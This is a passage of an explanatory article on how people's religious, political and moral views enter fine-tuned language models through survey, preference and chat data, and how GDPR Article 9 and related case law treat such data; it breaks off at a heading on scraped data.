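# Personal value data as sensitive data in fine-tuned language models

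## What personal value data is and how it enters a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies train these models first on enormous collections of text, then on smaller collections chosen to make them behave in a certain way. Some of the smaller collections record what individual people believe about God, government, abortion or children's duties to their parents. Researchers and companies use these collections to build chatbots that serve people who disagree with one another, to tailor a chatbot to a single user, or to predict how people would answer a survey.

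Personal value data is information that states or shows an identifiable person's religious, political or moral views. A person is identifiable even from a participant number if somebody holds a list that matches numbers to people. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data about many of these views unless an exception applies.

### Stated views, choices and guesses

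The plainest case of personal value data is a person's answer to a question about their views. In the General Social Survey (GSS), which has covered American adults since 1972, respondents state their political views directly by choosing one of seven labels, from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative".

People also show their views by what they choose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. One user prefers a reply about the support of faith and another prefers a reply about healing taking time, though neither has answered a question about religion. A single pick proves little, since the user may have liked the wording, but many picks together are stronger evidence. The researchers showed 15,000 adults in five countries 20 prompts each, from a pool of everyday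 requests such as writing help and gift ideas. For most prompts, three of the four replies differed along a scale of values, for instance from traditional and religious to secular. The researchers scored these picks 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged them to give each participant a position on the scale. On the religious-to-secular scale, this position measures a participant's religious outlook, using only their opinions of chatbot replies to everyday requests.

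A recorded view can also be someone else's guess about what a person believes. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* and had a model predict their survey answers. Participants stated the answer in the interview for about one survey item in ten, and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. In the researchers' example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. That inference is harmless, but someone could use the same reasoning to infer a person's religion from their weekly routine or choice of school. Even a wrong guess, once filed under a person's name, is a record of their supposed beliefs, and it can do as much damage as a right one.

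Plenty of preference data has nothing to do with values, such as a liking for short replies or bullet points. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people what mattered to them in a chatbot. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness scored between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, and ratings like these reveal little about anyone's politics. But a single choice between replies can reflect both taste and values. If the chosen reply mentions faith and is also shorter, a developer who has only the choice cannot tell which feature led the person to pick it.

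Anonymous opinion totals also fall outside the definition, because a statement such as "most adults in this country oppose the death penalty" describes nobody in particular. This holds only while the group is large or divided. If a table reports that all 20 members of a congregation gave the same answer, it reveals each member's answer. A list of individual answers also doesn't become a total when the names are deleted. The PRISM ratings carry pseudonymous numbers instead of names, but somebody could still link the numbers to people. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the participants back and, with their consent, joined the new answers to the old profiles.

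### How an answer changes a model

In a hypothetical study, researchers recruit 1,000 people and collect 60 answers from each on religion, politics and morality, for a total of 60,000 answers. Twenty participants, or 2%, belong to a small religious group. One of them is participant 417, whose name appears only on a separate list that the researchers keep. The researchers want a model that predicts how different people would answer, and they plan to release it for anyone to download.

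The researchers start from an existing model. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each step of the calculation feeds into the next. Even a small model has a few billion of them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, and the simplest form uses example answers. The researchers write a prompt with 417's age, region and religion, add a survey question with lettered options, and supply the letter that 417 chose. The training program calculates the probability the model gave that letter and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of this probability. In an illustrative case, raising the probability of 417's answer from 0.10 to 0.60 reduces the error from 2.30 to 0.51.

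*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes using this method to train Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, to turn a respondent's profile and a question into a one-line answer, with the respondents' actual answers as targets. Every example adjusts the same weights, so the finished model has no row or column that belongs to respondent 417. The model may still retain 417's answers, a problem called memorization, which is the retention of information specific to individual training examples.

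Preference training uses picks in place of correct answers. A person sees two replies to the same prompt and chooses the better one. In a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the error for one such pick is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the chosen reply and y₂ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the error is log 2, about 0.69. Training reduces the error by making the chosen reply more likely, relative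 to the rejected one, than it was at the start.

The formula doesn't represent the reason for a choice, so training reinforces whatever separates chosen replies from rejected ones, whether that is religious content or mere length. Kirk and colleagues saw the effect of length clearly in *PRISM-X*. Participants tended to pick longer replies, and the preference-trained models opened with replies of about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the untuned model.

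Neither kind of training has to change the original weights. Developers can instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the base model stays fixed. The most common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA trains two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 32 and one of 32 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The thin grids hold about 262,000 numbers, less than 2% as many. Developers can store an adapter as its own file and delete it later, which leaves the base model exactly as it was. In the invented study, though, a single adapter would hold the combined effect of all 1,000 participants.

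A developer can put a person's views in the prompt instead of training the model on them. The system stores a profile of the user as text and inserts it before each question. The weights don't change, and once the developer deletes the profile, the next reply no longer depends on it, whereas training leaves no separate text to delete.

The personalised model in *PRISM-X* falls between the two. It had ten learned vectors for each participant, which the system placed in front of the prompt like ten invisible words. A developer could easily erase one participant's vectors, but the same training run also used that participant's ratings to adjust the model's main weights and the shared components that are mixed to form every participant's vectors.

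### Where the data comes from

The design of PRISM, an open dataset published by Kirk and colleagues, shows why collections of preference data are sensitive. Zhang and colleagues call it the most diverse open preference dataset before their own. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, signed up through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023. They filled in a survey that covered age, ethnicity, marital status and, in their own words, religion, and wrote a short account of their core beliefs and guiding principles. They then had conversations with chatbots, normally two on any subject, two on something that represented their values, and two on something controversial in their own community. They rated up to four replies at a time on a sliding scale. The published dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each tied to a participant's profile. The instructions asked people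 to leave out names and addresses, but someone who already knows a participant's country, age, marital status and religion may be able to identify them without a name.

Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues at Meta built in 2025, is larger than PRISM and contains more data on each person. It holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator contributed 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. The researchers told annotators to rely solely on their own opinion and to talk with the model about something that represented their values, such as religion or politics, but to leave out anything that could identify them. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons, and the researchers also collected their political orientation. Meta released the dataset openly.

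Ordinary chatbot replies are so similar that a choice among them reveals little, so the researchers instructed a model to write replies representing diverse values. In their tests on everyday prompts, a set of four ordinary replies included at least one with traditional values about 15% of the time, compared with 60% under the new instruction. Each choice therefore teaches a model more about what people value, but also discloses more about the annotator.

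Survey archives supply people's views in bulk, already sorted by question. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports training four small models on three of these archives: the GSS, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. The GSS pool alone contained 4,706,940 training examples, including answers to the question with the seven political labels. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) describes fine-tuning on survey respondents' data to predict votes. The three archives publish respondent-level files without names, so the link to a person is much weaker than in PRISM. That link depends on whether a combination of answers and background details fits only one respondent.

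The interviews that Park and colleagues collected are richer than any of this. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, beginning with their life story and moving on to subjects such as experiences of arrest. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants then took the GSS, a personality test and a series of economic games and experiments, repeated them all two weeks later, and received $60 for the first round. For the main simulations, the researchers put each person's transcript in a model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), such simulations in the original version of the study reproduced people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

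In the current version of the study, revised in 2026, the researchers also trained models on the data. Participants' own answers agreed across the two weeks 79.5% of the time. A leading commercial model, prompted with a person's interview and other survey answers, matched 72.8% of that person's answers. Training LoRA adapters for a smaller open model on other participants' interviews and answers raised its match rate from 69.0% to 75.2%. An adapter trained only on demographic details matched 62.2%. The gain came from detailed personal accounts, so anyone building such a system has a reason to collect more of them.

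Park and colleagues' data is more restricted than the preference datasets. They released neither the interviews nor the simulations built on them, and they share the survey answers only with academic researchers. The participants consented only to academic use. That restriction matters because three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour.

All of these people knew they were taking part in a study. Most users of commercial chatbots do not think of themselves as study participants, but their conversations are probably the largest source of personal value data. A person who asks a chatbot how to tell a parent about losing faith, for example, also reveals a religious view. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University examined the privacy policies of six leading American developers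 and found that all six trained on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not. By August 2026, practices appeared more varied. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) describes some services that train on chats only with the user's permission and others that do so unless the user objects.

OpenAI turns data sharing on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts, free or paid. Opting out protects only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training*. Even after a user opts out, the company may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. That click is the same kind of signal as a PRISM rating. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats or, by default, on data from business accounts.

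Anthropic presents training on chats as the user's decision. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a setting that lets the company train on chats and keep them for five years, though Stanford University (2025) described the change as training by default unless the user opts out. Incognito chats are not used for training. In *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic commits to separating chats from the user's ID before using them and to filtering or obscuring sensitive data. These steps help, but a message about leaving a small church in a small town may identify its writer even without an ID.

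Turning off Google's Keep Activity setting keeps future chats out of training unless the user sends feedback, according to the privacy notice reproduced by ConductAtlas, a policy-tracking site. Google said in its help pages in May 2026 that human reviewers may still read some chats for safety.

### Why developers want the data, and who bears the risk

There are serious reasons to collect such data. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 leading models on the everyday prompts from their survey and found that nearly all the English replies leaned toward secular and individualist values. The replies matched only 41% of the human preferences by the researchers' measure. Devout users in effect get a chatbot built for other people, and developers cannot easily correct this without learning what devout users prefer. Training can shift the balance. When the candidate replies differed enough, a DPO-trained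 model beat its original on traditional values in about 81% of comparisons, against 49% when they did not. An AI judge both chose the preferred replies and graded the results, so the figures show that models can learn such preferences but not how satisfied real users would be.

It is less clear whether developers need to keep the data tied to individuals. In *PRISM-X*, participants talked with several models without knowing which was which and rated them out of 100. The model with learned vectors for each person scored 5.8 points above the untuned model, while a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings, with no personal vectors, scored 4.3 points above the untuned model. The difference of 1.5 points is a small gain for keeping a learned profile of every user. However, pooling does not fully solve the problem, because the pooled model still trained on each person's ratings, and an average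 over 530 people is weak evidence of how well it served the smallest groups among them.

Despite these gains, disclosure can harm people. Depending on where they live, people can lose a job or their family's support if their religion or political allegiance becomes known, and in some countries they can be prosecuted. They also can't easily change their faith after a leak, as they could a password. People also seem to care how a system learns about them. The *PRISM-X* participants gave an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100 to methods that ask for their preferences or ratings, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits.

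Members of small religious or political groups have the most to gain from a model that reflects more than the majority's outlook, but they are also the easiest to single out in a dataset. Participant 417 in the invented study belongs to a small religious group and withdraws consent after the researchers have fine-tuned and released their model. The participant's 60 answers make up 0.1% of the training data but 5% of the 1,200 answers from the religious group (all figures are illustrative). The researchers can quickly delete the 60 rows from their table, but training on those rows has already changed the model's weights, and strangers have copies of the weights. What an erasure request (a legal demand to delete personal data) could still achieve for 417 depends partly on which of the 60 answers the law treats as sensitive.

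## Which moral, political and religious views the law treats as sensitive

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing certain kinds of personal data unless an exception applies. These include data revealing political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, and racial or ethnic origin. They also include genetic data, biometric data used for identification, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Processing means almost anything an organisation can do with data, including training a model on participant 417's answers. Moral views are not listed, so Article 9 protects a moral view only if it is also political, religious or philosophical, or reveals a view that is.

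An opinion is personal data about whoever holds it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of the GDPR binds courts in every member state, confirmed this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. According to a Future of Privacy Forum analysis reposted by Centennial Man (2025), the judges reasoned that personal views are inherently linked to their author. They also departed from the regulators' position that pseudonymised data is always personal data. 417's answers are clearly personal data for the researchers, who hold the list of names, but may not be for a stranger who downloads the table without names and has no realistic way to work out who 417 is.

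Legislators singled out the listed categories because misuse of such data can do serious harm. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025) traces the idea to European privacy laws of the 1970s, written with the continent's twentieth-century history in mind. The EU's 1995 data protection directive listed political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs, and the GDPR kept the wording. The GDPR protects such data because processing it can put fundamental rights and freedoms at significant risk, according to one of its recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose).

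The GDPR defines neither "political opinions" nor "religious or philosophical beliefs". "Political opinions" is easier to interpret and plainly covers party support, votes and positions on what the government should do. Since the word is "opinions", a casual or badly reasoned view counts as much as a lifelong commitment. Religious belief plainly covers a stated faith. It probably also covers an answer of "no religion", because that answer reveals the person's position on religion, and European human rights judges have long extended freedom of religion to atheists and agnostics.

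### Views that data reveals indirectly

Lawyers have argued most about the word "revealing". The leading case is the CJEU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of organisations that received public money to declare their private interests, and a state ethics commission published most of each declaration online. OT, who ran such an organisation, did not file a declaration, which would have named OT's spouse, cohabitee or partner. A reader who sees that a man's partner is also a man can work out his sexual orientation, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

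The judges held that publishing such data amounts to processing special-category data, because a reader could reach the sensitive fact by comparison or deduction. They read Article 9 broadly, both where it refers to data "revealing" political or religious views and where it refers to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. "Concerning" could suggest a more direct link, but the judges refused to draw that distinction because it would weaken the protection. The Lithuanian court had also asked about political opinions, although the formal answer mentions only sexual orientation. The reasoning fits political and religious views at least as well, since Article 9 already uses the wider word for them.

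A year later, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU took the same approach to Facebook, which collected data on its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked it to their accounts. The court held that the prohibition applies if the data reveals a religious belief, for example, even if the information is wrong or the company was not looking for it. It also applies if the information concerns somebody other than the user. If 417 writes in a free-text answer that their parents belong to a strict church, the answer is sensitive data about the parents as well.

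The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, condensed these rulings into a test in its draft guidelines of October 2024. *The legal bases for processing of non-sensitive and sensitive data* (Korff, 2024) quotes the test as whether it is "objectively possible to infer sensitive information" from the data, regardless of whether anyone intends to do so.

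Critics object that almost any data could count as sensitive. Surnames can suggest ethnic origin, grocery orders religious diets, and postcodes voting habits. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* described the *OT* judgment as a very broad reading of the GDPR, and Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* calls distinguishing ordinary from sensitive data a key challenge. The problem also grows as software gets better at guessing, because a language model may now be able to infer sensitive details from a shopping list that would have revealed nothing in 1995.

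The judges answered that a narrower reading would defeat the rule's purpose. A company that could not ask for people's religion could record their visits to religious websites instead. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership would prefer to regulate sensitive uses of data rather than sensitive categories, since fixed categories burden harmless uses and can miss harmful ones. The centre is part of a law firm, Hunton Andrews Kurth, whose business clients would gain from looser rules, but its complaint about harmless uses is fair. The proposal works less well for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot control how people later use it.

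Two rulings from 2026 suggest limits to the broad reading. In the CJEU's *Case C-474/24* (2026), four athletes challenged the online publication of their doping bans. The judges kept the deduction test but found that a doping ban does not, in principle, reveal anything about an athlete's health, and that even the name of the banned substance is generally not enough. The name could reveal health information in combination with other facts, for example if an athlete took the drug for a specific medical condition without applying for permission. The ruling concerns health, but the reasoning should also apply to beliefs, so a fact with many likely explanations would not reveal a person's religion merely because one of them is religious.

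Finland's Supreme Administrative Court set a different kind of limit in April. A parish had sent members information about a church election in envelopes that named the election and the church, so a spouse or flatmate could see that the recipient was a member. According to PPC Land's *Finland's top court rules church envelope did not breach GDPR* (2026), the judges treated membership as special-category data, although it indicates a person's beliefs only with some probability. But they considered it less sensitive than a direct statement of belief, which was one reason they found the mailing lawful. Most Finns belong to the Evangelical Lutheran Church, so membership is fairly weak evidence of what any one of them believes, whereas membership of a small religious group like 417's is usually much stronger evidence.

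Neither court gave a figure for how probable an inference has to be. The Finnish approach seems more workable for training data because it lets researchers handle weak clues less strictly than stated beliefs, while still recognizing that those clues can cause harm.

### Datasets that mix sensitive and ordinary answers

Survey and preference datasets usually mix ordinary answers with sensitive ones. Under paragraph 89 of the CJEU's Meta ruling, if an organisation collects data as a block and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. The ruling introduces inseparability with the words "in particular", so it is unclear whether this is a requirement or only the clearest example. The EDPB's draft guidelines, in the passage that Korff quotes, are closer to the second reading, because they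 describe any set with at least one sensitive item as sensitive in its entirety, "in particular" if nobody could separate the items.

The difference between the two readings matters for a survey table, where each question has its own column and researchers can easily store the answers about religion separately. On the stricter reading, separating them might not help as long as they remain part of one set. Interviews are a problem on either reading. In those that Park and colleagues collected, for example, a participant may mention a religious upbringing at any point. Chat logs are no easier to sort. The rule therefore affects free-form data most, which developers also find most useful.

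Even if a table keeps sensitive data separate, researchers can mix it back in when they write their training examples. In the invented study, every prompt states 417's religion, so even an example about keeping promises reveals it. All 60 examples therefore contain special-category data. If the researchers had left religion out of the prompt, they would have had to judge each of the 60 answers separately.

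### When a moral conviction is a philosophical belief

Many moral views fall under Article 9 because they are also religious beliefs or political opinions. Someone who thinks euthanasia is wrong because life belongs to God holds a religious belief, and someone who thinks the state should ban it holds a political opinion. Article 9 covers convictions with neither religious nor political content, such as the view that lying is always wrong, only if they are philosophical beliefs. None of the CJEU rulings above depended on the meaning of that phrase, so the nearest guidance comes from human rights law and employment discrimination law. Both apply only by analogy, and neither settles what the GDPR means.

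The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in education. In *Campbell and Cosans v United Kingdom* (1982), two mothers relied on this requirement to object to corporal punishment in their sons' Scottish schools. The court distinguished convictions from opinions and ideas, holding that a conviction must reach "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". The mothers' view qualified because it concerned the integrity of the person, which the court considered a weighty matter.

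Holding a view strongly is not enough to meet this standard. In *Pretty v United Kingdom* (2002), a terminally ill woman argued that the refusal to let her husband help her die without facing prosecution violated her freedom of belief. The European Court of Human Rights did not doubt that she firmly held her views on assisted suicide, but it ruled that not every opinion or conviction is a protected belief.

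British employment judges turned the Strasbourg test into a checklist in *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009), a case about an executive who said he had lost his job because of his convictions about climate change. To qualify as a philosophical belief under this checklist, a view must:

- be genuinely held;
- be a belief, and not just an opinion based on the information currently available;
- concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour;
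- reach the level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance that the Strasbourg judges described;
- be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with the fundamental rights of others.

In 2020 an employment tribunal applied the checklist to Jordi Casamitjana, an ethical vegan who avoided animal products in clothing as well as food and arranged much of his daily life around not exploiting animals. The tribunal found that ethical veganism was a philosophical belief. In *Conisbee v Crossley Farms* (2019), a tribunal judge had refused vegetarianism the same status, partly because people become vegetarians for many different reasons. Neither decision binds other tribunals, but together they suggest that a conviction that organises much of a person's life is more likely to qualify than a habit people adopt for varied reasons.

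These tests only partly fit data protection. In employment law, a protected belief creates duties for other people, which gives judges a reason to set a threshold. But Article 9 is meant to protect people from what others might do with sensitive information about them. Under the Meta ruling, it does not matter whether the revealed information is correct, so requiring a belief to be genuine makes little sense for a dataset. Requiring a view to be worthy of respect also fits poorly, because people with widely despised views may suffer most from disclosure.

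The requirements of weight and coherence carry over better. Without some such threshold, every preference with a reason behind it would be a philosophical belief, and the word "philosophical" would add nothing. But the threshold applies to the belief, and the data only has to reveal that belief. Even a single letter in a survey table can reveal a cogent and serious conviction.

### Five hard cases

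In the trolley problem, a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and the participant says whether they would divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people say they would. That answer is compatible with many moral outlooks, or with no settled outlook, so like the name of the substance in the doping case, it probably reveals nothing protected on its own. But if participant 417 answered twenty such dilemmas and refused every time to sacrifice one person, even to save thousands, the pattern would look like a considered conviction about what people may do to one another.

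A view on abortion is a much clearer case. The legality of abortion is politically disputed in most countries, so an answer about what the law should be states a political opinion. Saying only that abortion is morally wrong does not state one, but a reader could infer the participant's political opinion from it with some confidence, and perhaps their religion too. Researchers should treat both answers as special-category data.

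A participant's choice between two chatbot replies about taxation is harder to classify. If one reply argues for higher taxes on the rich and the other for lower taxes, the participant might choose the first out of agreement or mere curiosity. Athanasios Rantos was the Advocate General in the Meta case, an adviser who proposes a ruling to the judges. According to JD Supra's *CJEU Advocate General Issues Opinion*, he questioned whether such a distinction, between mere interest in certain information and belonging to a protected category, is relevant or always possible. A commentary on Mondaq makes a similar point about advertising, where grouping people by their interests can reveal their politics or religion.

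The doping ruling points the other way for a single choice, and some arithmetic shows why the number of choices matters. In an illustrative case, 30% of participants favour higher taxes. They choose the first reply 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. After one such choice, the probability that a participant favours higher taxes is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 0.43$$

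This is not much higher than the 30% before the choice. If the participant sides with higher taxes in eight out of ten comparisons, and the choices are otherwise independent, the probability rises to about 90%. A long log of choices stored under the same user number is therefore almost certainly sensitive, even though a single choice may not be. A written explanation can reveal the participant's view directly, since they may write that they agree with the reply.

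A vector of survey scores summarises many answers as numbers, such as 0.8 for religiosity and −0.3 for economic conservatism. Whoever calculated the scores has already inferred the person's views, as Zhang and colleagues did when they derived a religious-to-secular position from people's choices. That position can be sensitive even though each choice looked harmless. According to Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-252/21 Meta Platforms and Others*, Rantos considered that data can be sensitive individually or in aggregate if it allows profiling by sensitive characteristics.

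The learned vectors in *PRISM-X* are a less obvious case, because their numbers have no labels and nobody can tell a person's religion by looking at them. Under the EDPB's test, they would still be sensitive if somebody could train a program to predict religion from them. Developers can check whether this is possible before they decide how to store the vectors.

A view that only 2% of a sample holds is not sensitive just because it is rare. A preference for cold tea, for example, is not a protected belief. But an unusual answer can point to a small group. Suppose that 18 of the 20 members of participant 417's religious group avoid all screens one day a week, and that 49 of the other 980 participants do the same (illustrative figures). Of the 67 people who avoid screens, 27% belong to the group, compared with 2% of the whole sample. The answer makes membership about thirteen times as likely,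 yet most people who gave it are not members. The Finnish ruling suggests that a probability like this could be enough to make the answer sensitive, but the doping ruling suggests that it might not be. A careful researcher would assume that it is enough, especially if the table also records each participant's region.

### How other countries draw the list

Legislators outside the EU have made different choices about which beliefs deserve extra protection. The table compares the GDPR with five other laws.

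| Law | Religious beliefs | Political opinions | Philosophical or moral beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation | Listed | Listed | Philosophical beliefs listed |
| California: Consumer Privacy Act | Listed | Not listed | Philosophical beliefs listed |
| Virginia: Consumer Data Protection Act | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Brazil: General Data Protection Law | Listed | Listed | Only membership of a philosophical organisation |
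| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act | Not named, but "belief" covers them | Listed | "Ideology" and "belief" listed |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law | Listed | Not named | Not named |

None of the six laws names moral views. South Korea's comes closest, since it covers "ideology" and "belief" without limiting either to religion or philosophy. Virginia's is the narrowest on beliefs, covering a moral conviction only if that conviction reveals a religious one. China's has an open-ended list. It defines sensitive information as information whose leak or illegal use could easily harm someone's dignity or safety, and gives religious belief as one example. Political opinions could meet that definition, but this is unclear from the text.

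The laws also differ on inference and purpose. Brazil's law extends its rules for sensitive data to processing that reveals such data and can harm the person. This resembles the CJEU's approach but adds the condition of harm. Purpose matters under California's law, whereas the judges in the Meta case refused to give it weight. Californians can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, but only if the business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about them. The same set of answers could therefore fall under the stricter rules in France but not in California if the developer had no such purpose.

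Some places have no formal list of sensitive data. According to the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, regulators in Singapore and Hong Kong issue guidance on which information needs more protection, and under Canada's federal privacy law, sensitivity depends on context. A view missing from a list is usually still personal data, so the ordinary privacy rules still apply to it.

International datasets fall under several of these laws. Community Alignment, for example, records the political orientation of annotators in five countries. If each country's law applies to its own residents, that column is special-category data for the French and Italian annotators and sensitive data for the Brazilians, but ordinary personal information for the Californians. A developer who wants a single rule for the whole dataset has to start from the strictest law, the GDPR, and find an exception to its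 prohibition before training begins.

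## Legal grounds for training on sensitive views

Anyone who trains a model on sensitive views in the EU must meet two requirements of the GDPR. They need a legal basis under Article 6, which applies to all personal data, and an exception under Article 9(2) to the prohibition on processing special-category data. For example, a company with a legal basis for processing data about its users' religions still breaks the law if no exception applies.

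Both duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and is legally responsible for the processing. In the invented study, the controller is the university that employs the researchers. A company that downloads the study's table and trains its own model on it also becomes a controller, at least if it can identify the participants, and then needs its own legal basis and exception.

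### The legal basis

Article 6 offers six legal bases. Public universities often rely on their public task, and consent can serve as a legal basis as well as an exception. Companies tend to prefer "legitimate interests", because this basis doesn't require them to ask anybody. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, which the board adopted in final form in November, set out three conditions, and a controller must meet all of them:

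- The interest is lawful, clearly articulated and already present.
- The controller could not reasonably achieve the same thing just as effectively by less intrusive means.
- The interests and rights of the people in the data do not outweigh the controller's interest.

A company that wants its chatbot to serve devout users better has a lawful and clear interest, but it will find it harder to show that it needs the data. The personal vectors in *PRISM-X* added little to pooled ratings, so a company would struggle to justify keeping a profile of every user's values. The balance of interests depends partly on what people expect. A paid survey participant expects researchers to use the answers, but someone who argued about God on a forum in 2009 did not expect to help train a commercial model. The EDPB tells controllers to make and document this assessment before they start processing.

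A legitimate interest, however strong, doesn't lift the prohibition in Article 9. Most of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2) cover particular settings such as employment, medical care and litigation. Four could apply to training on people's values: explicit consent, data that people have manifestly made public, scientific research, and the internal work of bodies with a political or religious aim.

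### Explicit consent

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For special-category data it must also be explicit, meaning the person clearly states their agreement, and the controller must be able to prove it. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. Chatbot providers that train on conversations unless the user objects therefore do not have explicit consent for the religious and political views in them, and need a different exception.

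Consent is the best option for the researchers in the invented study because they can ask participants directly. The consent form has to say that they will fine-tune a model on participants' answers about religion, politics and morality, and release it to anyone who wants a copy. A form that mentions only "research into public opinion" leaves out the step that creates most of the risk. The GDPR's recitals allow people to consent to an area of research when researchers can't yet describe every use, but a commercial product is hard to fit into that allowance. The people whom Park and colleagues interviewed agreed only to academic use, so a company could not build a product on their interviews without asking them again.

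Consent also covers only the person who gives it. If a participant mentions their parents' church, they cannot consent on their parents' behalf. Researchers can remove such remarks from a survey's free-text answers fairly easily, but in a two-hour interview about someone's life they would have to cut much of what makes the interview useful. Since people can withdraw consent at any time, researchers who rely on it also need a plan for what to do with the model when someone withdraws.

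### Views that people have made public themselves

Article 9(2)(e) lifts the prohibition for data that the person has "manifestly made public". Developers who copy posts from the internet rely on this exception, but it applies only if the person made the data public themselves and did so clearly.

In the Meta ruling of 2023, the CJEU held that people do not make their views public by visiting a website about religion or politics. Clicking a "like" button does so only if the user has chosen beforehand, through settings and in full knowledge, to show such clicks to an unlimited number of people. A candidate's campaign page clearly meets this standard and a message to a closed prayer group clearly does not, but many posts are harder to classify because a website made them public by default. A developer who has copied millions of such posts can rarely tell which people deliberately chose to make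 their views public.

Data in an open dataset may not have been "manifestly made public by the person" it describes. Anyone can download PRISM, but the researchers, not the participants, published the answers. The participants agreed to take part in a study with open data, which may meet this condition, but a company that trains on the dataset shouldn't assume that public availability alone does.

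The exception for data that a person has manifestly made public does not extend to other data on the same subject. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. The CJEU ruled that this did not allow Facebook to process other data about his orientation, collected from websites and apps elsewhere, to target advertising. Likewise, if someone states their religion in a blog post, the exception does not cover other data that reveals it. The rest of the GDPR still applies to the blog post itself, so the developer also needs a legal basis for processing it.

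### Research, churches and political parties

To use the research exception in Article 9(2)(j), a controller must show that it needs the data for scientific research and identify an EU or national law that permits the processing, with suitable safeguards. The rules therefore vary by country. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets researchers process special-category data without consent if the processing is necessary for their research and their interests substantially outweigh those of the participants. They must anonymise the data as soon as the research allows. They may publish personal data only with consent, or if they cannot present events of contemporary history without publishing it.

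Under German law, the invented study might be able to train and test a model inside the university without consent. If somebody could recover 417's answers from the model, releasing it would be much harder to defend, because doing so would come close to publishing those answers.

Companies also do research, and governments are arguing about how much of it should qualify. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, has proposed a definition that would include research supporting innovation and allow a commercial interest. Governments negotiating over the proposal have considered stricter criteria. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, these include autonomy and independence, a contribution to the public interest, transparency and verifiable results. A product team that tunes a chatbot on users' political views and keeps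 the results secret would probably fail the stricter test. It might also fail the Commission's, which still requires the aim of adding to society's knowledge.

The exception for non-profit bodies with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim is much narrower. Such a body may process data only about members, former members and people in regular contact with it, and it may not disclose the data to outsiders without those people's consent. A church could use this exception to fine-tune an assistant on questions its members have asked the clergy, as long as it didn't release the assistant outside the church. Neither a technology company nor the researchers in the invented study could use the exception. If 417's religious group trained a model on its members' answers and posted it online, it would also need the members' consent.

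### The dispute over scraped data

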